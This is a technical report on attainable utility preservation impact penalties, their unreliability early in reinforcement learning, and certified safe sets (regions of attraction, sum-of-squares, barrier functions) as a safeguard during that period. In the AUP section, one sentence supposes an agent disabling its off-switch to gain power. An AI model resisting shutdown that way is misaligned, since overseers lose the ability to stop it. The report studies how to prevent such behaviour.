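# Keeping an agent inside a certified safe set while it learns its impact penalty

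## Impact penalties that have to be learned, and the period before they are

Reinforcement learning trains a software agent to act in ways that earn it more numerical reward over time. The people who design rewards leave things out. If a factory robot earns reward only for assembling widgets, its training gives it no reason to avoid spilling paint. One proposed remedy is an impact penalty, which the designer subtracts from the reward in proportion to how much an action changes the world, or changes what the agent could still do in it. With a good penalty, the designer would not have to list every bad side effect beforehand.

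Some of the most studied impact penalties are unreliable at the start of training. They depend on estimates of what the agent could still achieve, which the agent has to learn by acting. Until it has learned them, the penalty may be zero or noise. Control theory has a tool that might help during this period, called a certificate. A certificate is a function whose checkable properties prove that a system never leaves a given set of states, or never reaches an unsafe one. An agent that stayed inside a certified set would have some protection while its penalty was still worthless. How much protection it needs depends on what goes into the penalty and how the penalty goes wrong early on.

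### States, policies and Q-functions

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and dynamics. The dynamics give the next state (or the probability of each possible next state) from the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Because rewards arrive over many steps, the model also needs a way to weigh sooner rewards against later ones. It uses a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. At γ = 0.996, a reward 100 steps away counts for about two thirds as much as an immediate one, and a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ) = 250.

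The value V(s) of a state s is the discounted total that the agent can expect from there on. The Q-function does the same for a state together with a first action. The textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) defines it as

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)],

where s′ is the next state and E is the average over the possible next states. In words, it is the reward for taking action a now plus the discounted value of wherever a leads. If V assumes the best possible behaviour after the first step, then Q is the optimal Q-function. Impact penalties use the optimal version, because they are about what the agent could get, whether or not it ever tries to get it.

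### What attainable utility preservation subtracts

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced attainable utility preservation, or AUP. Besides the primary reward R, the designer supplies N auxiliary rewards R₁ to R_N. The agent must also have a no-op, an action that amounts to doing nothing. Write Qᵢ for the optimal Q-function of the i-th auxiliary reward. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

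Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op) |.

So the agent compares acting with not acting, one auxiliary goal at a time, and adds up the differences. Doing nothing always costs zero. The raw sum depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards, so Turner and colleagues divide it by a scale, usually Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, no-op), and weight the result by a number λ:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s).

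The auxiliary rewards need not resemble anything the designer cares about. In the gridworld experiments they were random numbers between 0 and 1, one for each state. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) hopes that an agent which retains its ability to optimise random goals also retains its ability to optimise the correct one. One of the test levels illustrates why it might. An agent on its way to a goal cell can push a crate into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, or take a slightly longer route and push the crate sideways. Pushing it into the corner cuts off every state in which the crate is somewhere else. Some of the random rewards will happen to favour those states, so the Q-values for those rewards drop.

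The penalty counts increases in the agent's ability to earn auxiliary reward as much as decreases. An agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to pursue nearly everything, and a penalty on decreases alone would not discourage this. If the penalty's weight λ is above 1, the agent never finishes these levels. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, after which it can earn no auxiliary reward. The penalty for finishing therefore equals the whole scale, and the net reward for finishing is 1 − λ.

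Recent papers still use the idea. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a design for agents that accept correction and shutdown, and includes an AUP-style term computed on the agent's beliefs. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of the penalty but replace the learned Q-functions with arbitrary scoring functions, such as a hand-written safety check or a smaller language model.

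### How two agents learned their penalties

Nobody hands the agent its auxiliary Q-functions. In the gridworlds it learned them by Q-learning, which keeps a table with one entry per state and action. After taking action a in state s and landing in s′, the agent adjusts a single entry:

Qᵢ(s, a) ← Qᵢ(s, a) + α · [ Rᵢ(s, a) + γ · max Qᵢ(s′, a′) − Qᵢ(s, a) ],

where the maximum runs over the next actions a′ and α is a step size. The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a fresh one built from the reward just received and the table's own entry for the next state. The agent makes this update for every auxiliary reward, and for R_AUP itself, in the same pass.

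The gridworld agent of Turner and colleagues had five actions (four moves and the no-op), at most 20 steps per episode, 30 auxiliary rewards, γ = 0.996 and λ = 0.67. It trained for 6,000 episodes. For the first 4,000 it acted at random, without using any Q-function, so the penalty had no influence on its behaviour for two thirds of training. It could repeatedly wedge the crate in the corner or bump into the simulated human. For the other 2,000 episodes it took a random action with probability 0.2 at each step and otherwise took the action that looked best under R_AUP. The random behaviour did no harm, since the level reset after every episode and Turner and colleagues scored the policy at the end of training.

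A Q-table does not work in much larger environments. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applies AUP to SafeLife, a game built on Conway's Game of Life with billions of states. The agent earns reward for creating or removing certain cell patterns and can destroy other, fragile ones as it does so. Training took five million steps in three stages. For the first 100,000 steps, the agent moved at random to collect images for a neural network that compresses each observation into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. For the next million steps, the agent pursued the auxiliary reward without any penalty and fitted a second network to its Q-function. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, the agent trained on the actual task with the Q-network frozen, while λ rose linearly from 0.001 to 0.1.

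The penalty's weight rises slowly because an agent penalized too heavily too early does not have time to adapt its policy and settles on doing nothing. But the slow rise also extends the period of weak restraint well beyond the 1.1 million steps without a penalty. The penalty starts at a hundredth of its final weight and reaches half of it only around step three million. Freezing the network also makes any errors it contains at step 1.1 million permanent. When Turner and colleagues gave the compressed observation more dimensions, the auxiliary rewards became harder to learn, and in most settings the agent's side effects increased. That is a correlation in a hyperparameter sweep, but it is what one would expect if a badly learned Q-function produces a bad penalty.

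The final policies were good. On one of the easier tasks, the AUP agent ended with 27.8% of the side effects of an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty. But Turner and colleagues acknowledge that because the method only regularises the learned policy, "AUP can still make expensive mistakes during training."

### Convergence without a rate

For finite sets of states and actions, Turner and colleagues prove that AUP's learned penalty, the learned R_AUP and the Q-function built on it all converge with probability 1. The proof assumes that the scale is positive and converges, and that the step sizes shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. It also assumes that the policy becomes greedy only in the limit of infinite exploration, which in effect means that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

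That guarantee covers only the limit. It gives no rate of convergence, so it does not bound the error after 4,000 episodes or any other finite number. (Finite-sample bounds for Q-learning exist, under further assumptions.) The experiments also do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, which require the squared step sizes to have a finite sum, because they used a constant step size of 1. This is harmless in a gridworld with deterministic dynamics, but it means the theorem describes a slightly different procedure from the one in the experiments. The missing rate seems to matter in practice. Performance in the crate level fell as γ approached 1, because the auxiliary Q-values took more samples to learn. According to the notes to a copy of the code, *Attainable Utility Preservation*, 4,000 episodes were too few for the Q-values to converge in one larger level.

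The exploration condition is the hardest to reconcile with safety, because it requires the agent to keep trying the actions that a safety guarantee would forbid. This does no harm in a game that resets, but a robot that has broken a machine cannot go back and try the other actions.

How wrong can the penalty be in the meantime? Suppose every estimate Q̂ᵢ is within ε of the true Qᵢ, for all states and actions. The difference Q̂ᵢ(s, a) − Q̂ᵢ(s, no-op) contains two such estimates, so it can be off by 2ε, and taking absolute values cannot make the error larger. Summing over N auxiliary rewards gives

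| estimated penalty − true penalty | ≤ 2Nε.

The errors reach this bound when each estimate for the action is off by ε in one direction and each estimate for the no-op is off by ε in the other. Turner and colleagues use the same inequality in reverse, waiting until each Q-function is within ε/(2N) so that the penalty is within ε.

In the gridworld, the bound allows a large error in the penalty even when the Q-values are estimated well. A Q-value there can be as large as 250, so an error of 1 is 0.4% of the range, which most people would call a well-trained estimate. But with 30 auxiliary rewards, an error of 1 in each Q-value can shift the penalty by 60. An ordinary step that the agent can undo with one step back changes each auxiliary Q-value by at most about 1 (the quicker the way back, the smaller the possible change), so its true penalty is at most about 30, half the possible error. Any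 action whose true penalty is below 2Nε may appear to have no penalty at all.

Dividing by the scale does not remove the problem, because the scale is also a sum of N estimates and can be off by Nε. Write P and S for the true penalty and the true scale. As long as Nε is smaller than S, the error in the weighted penalty is at most

λ · Nε · (2 + P/S) / (S − Nε).

The bound grows without limit as Nε approaches S. If the table begins at zero, the error in each no-op entry equals its true value. These true values sum to S, so Nε is at least S and the bound provides no guarantee at the start of training.

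### A penalty of zero

What does the agent experience at that point? If every entry of a table starts at the same number c, then for every state and every action

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ | c − c | = 0.

Before the agent has learned the penalty, shoving the crate into the corner incurs the same penalty as standing still, so the agent is least restrained at the start of learning. If c is zero, the scale is also zero and the weighted penalty is 0/0, so the programmer has to choose a convention. The theorem excludes this case by assuming a positive scale.

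Raising λ does not help, since any multiple of zero is zero. AUP's caution comes from the differences between Q-values, so starting with a high λ and lowering it later does not make the agent cautious before those differences are meaningful.

The penalty does not improve steadily over the next few updates either. Suppose the table starts at zero, the step size is 1, and there is one auxiliary reward, worth 0.5 in the current state. The agent moves up, and the entry for "up" becomes 0.5 while the no-op entry is still 0. Moving up now carries a penalty of 0.5, while shoving the crate, which the agent has not tried, carries none. Later the agent returns and tries the no-op. The state does not change, so the no-op entry becomes 0.5 plus γ times the 0.5 already entered for "up", which is about 1 at γ = 0.996. The penalty for "up" is still about 0.5, but every untried action in that state now has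 a penalty of about 1, the entire scale, as if it ended the episode. At this stage the penalty reflects which entries the agent has happened to update and has almost nothing to do with impact. It may well be too strict in states the agent has visited a few times. In a state the agent enters for the first time, all entries are still identical and the penalty is zero, so a first irreversible mistake can easily happen there.

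A neural network starts from random weights, so its early penalties are arbitrary and generally not zero. The SafeLife schedule doesn't apply the penalty until the network has trained for a million steps. This keeps the noise out of the reward, but leaves the agent with no impact penalty during those steps.

### Guarantees before first contact

Schimpf and Fluri (2022), in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, a post written during the AI Safety Camp research programme, turned this into a general objection. Their argument, which concerns very capable future systems, has three premises. Any system meant for the real world will have a first interaction with it. Nobody can currently guarantee that the system is ready for its task without such interaction, because every development environment leaves something out. Even simple tasks can have terrible side effects, such as a robot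 trampling a small child on its way to fetch coffee. They conclude that the system needs a fully functional method for limiting side effects by its first real-world interaction.

AUP and the two similar methods Schimpf and Fluri examine do not meet that standard, because each needs a warm-up period to learn its values. Values learned in a development environment may not carry over to the real world, and if the warm-up takes place in the real world, nothing rules out a catastrophe before it ends. Schimpf and Fluri credit AUP for its convergence result and call the direction very promising, but they judge it unsafe on first contact with the real world. They acknowledge that they ran no experiments.

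The dilemma seems broadly right, but its two halves are not equally hard. Simulation has some promise. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli mention robotics tasks for which techniques exist to transfer a policy from simulation to hardware, and the gridworld paper describes an agent that learns its auxiliary Q-functions on less ambitious tasks and reuses them on a more ambitious one. Both ideas would shorten the warm-up in the real world, but neither comes with a bound on the error of the transferred Q-values in the new setting, which is what matters under the 2Nε inequality.

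The conclusion, however, is stronger than the premises support. The premises establish that some safeguard has to work at first contact, but not that it has to be the impact penalty. If something else kept the agent from causing harm during the warm-up, the penalty could safely start at zero.

The comments under the post contain a candidate. A reader suggested treating a side-effect method as a prior that dominates at first and that the agent can gradually learn away. Fabian Schimpf, one of the post's two authors, replied that starting out more restrictive seemed sensible and compared it to work in nonlinear control where "the ROA is explored without leaving the stable region." The ROA, or region of attraction, is the set of states from which a system under a given policy settles back to a chosen resting state. Schimpf did not develop the comparison, and the exchange was about a different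 problem, how an agent could ever be allowed to do something drastic and good. The comparison arguably fits the warm-up problem better, because a control engineer who has proved that a region is safe can let the system gather data inside it, and the proof does not depend on an auxiliary Q-function.

Falling back on the no-op is a simpler safeguard, but it does not always work. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that an agent driving on a highway will probably crash if it does nothing. Tasks that need continuous control therefore need a fallback that takes action.

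### What kind of guarantee

None of this contradicts the two AUP papers. In both, Turner and colleagues write that they are concerned with the policy that training produces, and that AUP should be compatible with safe reinforcement learning, the field that tries to prevent irrecoverable mistakes while an agent is still learning. Lindner and colleagues draw the same line. They define side effects as those that would still occur if an oracle supplied the optimal policy for the given reward, and they place damage done by the learning process under safe exploration. There is a good argument for keeping the two problems apart. AUP does not prevent accidents during training. Turner and colleagues also note that a safe reinforcement learner with a bad objective can avoid every accident in training and still converge to a terrible policy.

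Still, "should be compatible" is a conjecture that neither paper tests. The auxiliary Q-functions have to be learned from the agent's experience, which safe reinforcement learning restricts. Methods that could be combined with them do exist. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Chow, Nachum and colleagues, presents algorithms that aim to respect a set of constraints both during and after training. But methods called "safe" offer very different levels of assurance, and a safeguard for the warm-up period could offer any of them.

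A guarantee that holds with certainty covers every trajectory: an agent that starts in the set stays in it, provided the assumptions about the dynamics are true. When those assumptions come from data, certainty is usually impossible, and the best substitute is a joint guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, nothing goes wrong in any state at any time during the run. A per-state guarantee is much weaker because it only bounds the chance of an error in each state or at each step, and those chances add up over a long run. SafeLife's period without a penalty lasts 1.1 million steps. If each step independently has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about two in three. Keeping the sum of the per-step chances to 1% would require a chance of at most one in 110 million at each step.

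A guarantee on average loss over time can hold with certainty and still permit many harmful steps. Overman and Bayati note that the original AUP has no formal guarantee on violation rates, so they adjust λ up after each harmful outcome and down after each harmless one. They prove that the average loss stays below a chosen target plus a term proportional to 1/t, where t is the number of steps, even if an adversary picks the states. The proof assumes that a baseline action never does harm and that every other action has a penalty above zero. A table of identical entries does not meet the second assumption. Even when both assumptions hold, a target of 1% allows about 11,000 harmful steps in 1.1 million. Overman and Bayati describe the method as less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and would pair it with monitoring of individual actions.

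## Estimating a region of attraction when the dynamics are known

A guarantee that covers every trajectory is easiest to get when the engineer knows the dynamics exactly. A learning agent rarely starts with this knowledge, but methods for uncertain dynamics build on the same theorem, so this report covers the known case first.

### Resting states and level sets

Under a fixed policy, the state x evolves as x_{t+1} = f(x_t) in discrete time or dx/dt = f(x) in continuous time, where f includes the policy's choice of action. An equilibrium is a state that the system never leaves, and we can shift the coordinates to put it at x = 0. It is stable if we can keep trajectories as close to it as we like by starting them close enough, and asymptotically stable if trajectories that start close enough also converge to it. The region of attraction (ROA) is the set of all states from which the trajectory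 converges to the equilibrium. For a marble released at rest inside a bowl, the equilibrium is the bottom and the ROA is everything within the rim.

A simulation can show that one trajectory converges, but a region contains infinitely many. Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way round this more than a century ago, using a function V that behaves like energy. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, a set of MIT course notes, introduces the idea with a damped pendulum. Nobody has a convenient formula for its motion, but its energy changes at a rate of −b times the squared speed, where b is the damping, so the energy can never rise. In general, V has to satisfy

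V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x in the region,

and it has to fall along trajectories. For every x other than 0 in the region, that means

V̇(x) = ∇V(x) · f(x) < 0 in continuous time, or
V(f(x)) − V(x) < 0 in discrete time.

Both expressions depend only on the current state, so checking them requires no simulation.

Take a level set {V ≤ c}, the set of all states where V is at most c. Suppose it is closed and bounded, V and f are smooth, and V falls everywhere in the set except at 0. Then the set is forward invariant and lies inside the ROA. Forward invariance in discrete time follows because if V(x) ≤ c, then V(f(x)) ≤ V(x) ≤ c, so the next state is also in the set. In continuous time, a trajectory could leave the set only if V were rising at the boundary, but V is falling there.

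Trajectories that start in the set V ≤ c converge to the resting state. For any small ε > 0, the states with ε ≤ V ≤ c form a closed, bounded set that excludes the resting state, so the fall in V has a smallest value m > 0 there. While V is at least ε, it drops by at least m per step (or per unit of time), so it is below ε after at most roughly (c − ε)/m steps. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, V goes to zero, and the resting state is the only state in the set V ≤ c where V = 0.

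### A case where the certificate is perfect

Tedrake's running example is the one-dimensional system

dx/dt = −x + x³,

which has resting states at 0, 1 and −1. With V = x²,

V̇ = 2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²).

This is negative exactly when 0 < |x| < 1. Every level set {x² ≤ c} with c < 1 therefore passes the test, and together these sets fill the interval (−1, 1). This interval is the entire region of attraction, because ±1 are themselves resting states and the cubic term drives any state beyond them to infinity.

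Even here, a different V can give a smaller estimate. SciML's *Estimating the Region of Attraction*, a software tutorial, fits a small neural network as V for the same system and gets the interval (−0.788, 0.821), about four fifths the length of the true interval. The tutorial checks its conditions only at sampled points, so its result is an unproven estimate.

### What a badly shaped V costs

In two dimensions the shape of V matters much more. The usual test case is the time-reversed Van der Pol oscillator,

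dx₁/dt = −x₂,
dx₂/dt = x₁ − μ(1 − x₁²)x₂,

where μ > 0 sets how distorted the motion is. The ordinary oscillator settles onto a closed loop. Running time backwards makes the origin attracting and turns the loop into the border of its ROA, so numerical integration can trace the true region for comparison.

Try the squared distance V = x₁² + x₂² first. The cross terms cancel and leave

V̇ = −2μ(1 − x₁²)x₂².

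This is zero on the axis x₂ = 0, so the strict condition fails in every disc around the origin. *A Converse Sum of Squares Lyapunov Result with a Degree Bound* (2012) reports the failure for a radius of 0.25. An extension, LaSalle's invariance principle, allows V to stay level at some states as long as the system cannot remain among them. On the axis dx₂/dt = x₁, so the system leaves it at once except at the origin, and the principle certifies every disc of radius less than 1. A larger disc contains states with |x₁| > 1 where V rises, so this V can certify no more than the unit disc, which at μ = 1 is a bit less than a quarter of the true region.

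The example also shows why the certificate has to be a level set. V decreases at (0, 10), which is far outside the ROA. A trajectory from there soon leaves the strip |x₁| < 1 where V decreases, and it does not converge to the origin.

A better candidate comes from the linear approximation ẋ = Ax near the origin. Solving PA + AᵀP = −I for P gives a quadratic V = xᵀPx that is guaranteed to decrease near the origin. For μ = 1 the result is V = 1.5x₁² − x₁x₂ + x₂², which *Combining Trajectory Data with Analytical Lyapunov Functions* (2021) takes from earlier work. Its level sets are tilted ellipses. V decreases inside them up to c ≈ 2.3, which gives an area of about 6.5, twice that of the disc but slightly under half that of the true region. At that level the ellipse touches the curve V̇ = 0 at two opposite points, which prevents it from growing in any direction.

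Published comparisons show the same sensitivity. In *SCORE*, Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026) certified 95% of the true area with a polynomial V from sum-of-squares programming, but only 37% with a simpler V built from a library of basis functions. The 37% comes from a statistical check at 99% confidence, not a proof. The same check certified 83% with the polynomial V, so most of the gap seems to come from the shape of V. *Data-driven approximation of regions of attraction* (2026) certified 45.53% on a variant of the oscillator, using a V made of flat pieces.

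Trajectories that start in the uncertified part of the region of attraction also converge, so an agent restricted to the certified set has less room to learn than it could safely have.

### Sum-of-squares programming

Guessing V by hand is of limited use. If f and V are polynomials, V̇ is too, and the conditions require certain polynomials never to be negative. This is very hard to decide in general, so sum-of-squares programming requires each of these polynomials to be a sum of squares of other polynomials, which is a stricter condition but easier to check.

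To look for such a sum, we write the polynomial as p(x) = zᵀQz, where z lists monomials and Q is a symmetric matrix. The polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when some valid Q is positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀQv ≥ 0 for every vector v. For example, let p = 1 − 2x² + x⁴ and z = (1, x, x²). The term x² can arise as x times x or as 1 times x², so matching its coefficient only requires Q₂₂ + 2Q₁₃ = −2. Q is not positive semidefinite if Q₂₂ = −2 and Q₁₃ = 0, but it is if Q₂₂ = 0 and Q₁₃ = −1, which corresponds to p = (1 − x²)². Searching for a positive semidefinite matrix under such linear constraints is a semidefinite program, a convex problem for which good solvers exist. For a fourth-degree polynomial in two variables, Q is 6 × 6 and has 21 independent entries, and this number grows quickly with the dimension of the state.

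V has to fall only inside the level set, so the program needs a way to ignore everything outside. A device called the S-procedure provides it. The program looks for a second polynomial σ, the multiplier, such that both

σ and −V̇ + σ · (V − c)

are sums of squares. Inside the level set the added term is zero or negative, so −V̇ must be at least zero for the whole expression to be. Outside, the added term is positive or zero and V may do as it likes. For the cubic system, σ = 2x² works, because

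−V̇ + 2x²(V − c) = 2(1 − c)x²,

which is plainly a square for any c below 1.

If V is unknown as well, the expression multiplies unknown coefficients of σ by unknown coefficients of V, and the problem is no longer convex. The standard remedy is to solve for one group at a time. Gulisano and Gabiccini (2025), in *Global stability of vehicle-with-driver dynamics via Sum-of-Squares programming*, use this loop:

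1. Find a starting V from the linear approximation at the resting state.
2. Keep V fixed. Find the largest c, and a multiplier to go with it, for which the certificate holds, then rescale V so that c = 1.
3. Keep V fixed. Fit as large an ellipsoid as possible inside {V ≤ 1}, which requires a second multiplier.
4. Keep both multipliers fixed and adjust V so that the ellipsoid can grow. Return to step 2 until it stops growing.

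The loop uses the ellipsoid because its size is easy to compute, unlike the volume of a general polynomial's level set. With a sixth-degree V and μ = 1, the final boundary almost matches the true one. Tedrake reports that such alternations tend to converge in a few rounds, but they are not guaranteed to find the best V.

The choice of shape to grow strongly affects how much of the region of attraction the estimate covers. In *Region of Attraction Estimation Using Union Theorem in Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2023), the version without a shape captures only a very small part of the Van der Pol system's region, while one that combines several shifted shapes covers more than 99%.

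If a solver fails to find a certificate, the system may still be safe. Some polynomials, such as Motzkin's x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1, are never negative but are not sums of squares. Tedrake adds that some stable polynomial systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree that is valid over the whole state space.

Dynamics that are not polynomial need extra work. For most robots, treating sin θ and cos θ as separate variables s and c, with the constraint s² + c² = 1, makes the analysis exact. Otherwise the engineer has to approximate the dynamics, sometimes with poor results. For a model of two connected electrical generators, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *LyZNet*, found that a sixth-degree sum-of-squares V based on a Taylor expansion certified only 18.53% of the true region, and raising the degree did not seem to help. The sum-of-squares method is still used, for example in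 *Impact of Reduced-Order Modelling on Sum-of-Squares Region-of-Attraction Certification* (2026), which applies it to the converters that connect power sources to the grid.

### Zubov's equation

Sum-of-squares programming looks for any V that satisfies some inequalities. Vladimir Zubov replaced the inequality for V̇ with an equation whose solution marks the exact border of the ROA:

∇W(x) · f(x) = −Ψ(x)(1 − W(x)).

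Here Ψ is a chosen function that is zero at the resting state and positive elsewhere. Suppose W solves the equation on an open region, with W(0) = 0, W strictly between 0 and 1 at every other state, and W approaching 1 at the border. Then, under mild technical conditions, that region is the entire ROA.

One can build such a W from the trajectories themselves. Let J(x) be the squared distance from the resting state, added up over the whole trajectory that starts at x:

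J(x) = ∫₀^∞ |x(t)|² dt.

If trajectories near the resting state converge to it exponentially fast, J is finite inside the ROA, grows without limit towards the boundary and is infinite outside. Setting W = 1 − exp(−kJ), with k > 0, maps these values to the interval from 0 to 1. Along a trajectory, J falls at the rate |x|², so W changes at the rate −k|x|²(1 − W), which is Zubov's equation with Ψ = k|x|².

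*Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2023) works this out for the cubic system, where J = −½ ln(1 − x²) and so W = 1 − (1 − x²)^(k/2). At k = 2, W is x², which is the V used earlier. That V therefore solves Zubov's equation, which explains why such a simple guess recovered the whole interval.

Lyapunov's inequality can have many solutions, but Zubov's equation is a partial differential equation that usually has no closed-form solution, and computing J requires the trajectories that Lyapunov's method was meant to avoid. In practice, one computes an approximate W and then proves the ordinary Lyapunov conditions for it on a level set below 1. Liu and colleagues did this with a neural network. For the Van der Pol system at μ = 3, they could verify their W only up to the level 0.640, but that level set covered 85.12% of the region of attraction, compared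 with 70.88% for a sixth-degree sum-of-squares V. At μ = 1, where the region is less distorted, the neural network covered 95.64% and the sum-of-squares V covered 94.17%.

*Estimating the Region of Attraction Using Polynomial Optimization* (2017) gives conditions under which level sets of polynomial Lyapunov functions approximate the true region of attraction arbitrarily closely, if the degree is high enough. The required degree may be large, depending on the method. In *Inner approximations of the region of attraction for polynomial dynamical systems* (2012), which deals with reaching a target set within a fixed time, the error for a scaled Van der Pol system falls from 18.3% at degree 9 to 3.1% at degree 18. For a one-dimensional cubic system, the error is still 4.54% at degree 28, even though x² has exactly the right level sets, because the method fits a polynomial to a function that jumps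 between 0 and 1 at the region's boundary, and polynomials approximate jumps poorly.

### Recovery, and what it costs

A forward invariant set guarantees only that the system stays inside it. The system may drift there forever or get stuck somewhere harmless. An ROA also guarantees that the system returns to a known state. This matters a lot while the agent's impact penalty is still useless, because the agent cannot undo many of the side effects such penalties target. A crate stuck in a corner of the gridworld may endanger nobody, but the resulting state lies outside the starting position's ROA under every policy.

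A trajectory that converges to the equilibrium can still pass through a forbidden state on the way. The engineer therefore has to choose a level set that contains no forbidden states, and forward invariance then keeps any trajectory that starts in the set from reaching one. Gulisano and Gabiccini include such limits in their search, and on the Van der Pol system they require |x₁| ≤ 1 throughout. The unit disc satisfies that limit, although it is a poor estimate of the whole ROA.

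The guarantee holds for only one policy, because f includes the policy. This can be an advantage. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) train the controller and V together to enlarge the region. For a learning agent it is mostly a disadvantage, since every policy update changes f and the old certificate does not apply to the new policy. The old certificate still proves that the old policy would bring the system back from any state in the set, if the agent switched to it in time.

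Estimating a region of attraction also requires a resting state. Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016), in *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems*, assume that the real system has one at a known place. They remark that without it one could not hope to prove attraction, but might still prove that the state stays bounded. Steady motion can count as a resting state, such as a car driving steadily on a highway, if x measures the deviation from it. The requirement is harder to meet in an open-ended task with no steady condition to return to.

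### From a decay rate to a return time

Convergence in the limit is not much use to an agent that has to be back by a certain time. A decay rate is. Suppose V shrinks by at least a factor β < 1 at every step, so that V(f(x)) ≤ βV(x). After n steps, V is at most βⁿ times its starting value. To bring it down from V₀ to a target ε, it is enough that

n ≥ ln(V₀/ε) / ln(1/β).

With β = 0.9 and a 100-fold fall in V, the right-hand side is 43.7, so 44 steps suffice. For a quadratic V, this means a tenfold fall in distance, measured by the square root of V. The state never quite reaches the equilibrium, so the designer has to decide how close counts as having returned.

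The cubic system shows how such a rate arises. In steps of 0.1 time units it becomes x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.1(−x_t + x_t³), and each step multiplies V = x² by (1 − 0.1(1 − x²))². This factor is below 0.9 whenever |x| ≤ 0.69, so an agent starting at 0.69 is guaranteed to be within 0.069 of the resting state after 44 steps. It actually takes 26 steps, because the factor decreases as the state approaches rest, while the bound uses 0.9 at every step.

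This gap widens towards the border of the ROA. In continuous time, the guarantee on {x² ≤ c} is V̇ ≤ −2(1 − c)V, and the rate 2(1 − c) goes to zero as c approaches 1. Starting from |x| = 0.99, the upper bound on the time for V to fall 100-fold is about 116 time units, while the actual time is only 4.3. Dividing the set into nested bands and using a separate rate for each would tighten the bound considerably. With a single rate, a larger certified set means a longer guaranteed return time, so a designer who needs the agent to return quickly may do better to certify a smaller set.

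## Barrier certificates and the safety filters built on them

A region of attraction guarantees that the agent can return to rest, which is more than many safety requirements call for. A delivery robot that only has to stay out of a stairwell can keep moving anywhere else indefinitely. A barrier certificate proves this weaker claim, that a system starting in one set of states never reaches another set.

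### Separating the start from the unsafe states

Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, start from dynamics dx/dt = f(x), a set of initial states and a set of unsafe states. They look for a differentiable function B with

B(x) ≤ 0 at every initial state,
B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state,
Ḃ(x) = ∇B(x) · f(x) ≤ 0.

B starts at or below zero, and if the last condition holds at every state, B never rises. The trajectory therefore cannot reach an unsafe state, because B is positive at every unsafe state. If there are disturbances, the condition has to hold for every value they can take.

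But requiring B never to rise anywhere is stronger than necessary. A trajectory from an initial state to an unsafe one must cross the surface B = 0, so it should be enough to control B there. Prajna and Jadbabaie's main theorem requires Ḃ ≤ 0 only on that surface, which is slightly too weak. *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, Prajna's 2005 doctoral thesis, gives a counterexample. Let dx/dt = 1 and B = x³, with initial states x ≤ −1 and unsafe states x ≥ 1. B is zero only at x = 0, where Ḃ = 3x² = 0, so all the conditions hold, yet x increases steadily and the system enters the unsafe set.

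The thesis instead requires Ḃ < 0 wherever B = 0, which does keep trajectories out of the unsafe set. Suppose a trajectory reached an unsafe state, and consider the last time B was zero before that. B is positive from then until the trajectory reaches the unsafe state, so its slope at that time cannot be negative, which contradicts the condition.

An agent that acts in discrete steps can cross the surface B(x) = 0 without landing on it, so the condition has to cover the whole set. Whenever B(x) ≤ 0, the next state must also have B ≤ 0.

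### No convergence, but a list of hazards

One of Prajna's examples shows how little a barrier certificate needs from the dynamics:

dx₁/dt = x₂,
dx₂/dt = −x₁ + x₁³/3 − x₂.

The origin attracts nearby states, and two resting states at x₁ = ±√3 are unstable. The initial states form a disc of radius 0.5 around (1.5, 0), and the unsafe states form a disc of radius 0.4 around (−1, −1). Prajna finds a fourth-degree polynomial B that proves every trajectory from the initial disc avoids the unsafe disc. No region of attraction contains the whole initial disc, because the unstable resting state (√3, 0) lies inside it. A trajectory from (1.2, 0) settles at the origin, while one from (1.9, 0) goes off to infinity. Computing the reachable states up to some fixed time would not prove safety either, because a trajectory that starts close enough to the unstable state can stay near it for arbitrarily long.

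A barrier certificate requires the designer to name the unsafe set in advance, and an impact penalty was meant to make such a list unnecessary. If the designer of the crate level does not think of the corner, the certificate will permit a crate there. The designer can instead describe a permitted region and call everything outside it unsafe. That protects against unforeseen hazards outside the region, but not against those inside.

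### From checking a policy to correcting its actions

A control barrier function is not tied to one policy, so it stays valid when the agent updates its own. It proves that in every state of the safe set at least one available action keeps the system safe. By convention the sign flips, and the safe set is now {h ≥ 0}. For dynamics dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the action, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require that for every x some available u satisfies

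∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The left side is the rate of change of h. On the right, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as a constant times h. At the boundary h must not fall. Further inside the set it may, and it may fall faster the larger h is. Some older definitions did not let h fall anywhere in the set, so an agent in the middle of a room could not approach a wall. Outside the set the right side is positive, so h has to rise, which brings back an agent that a modelling error has pushed out.

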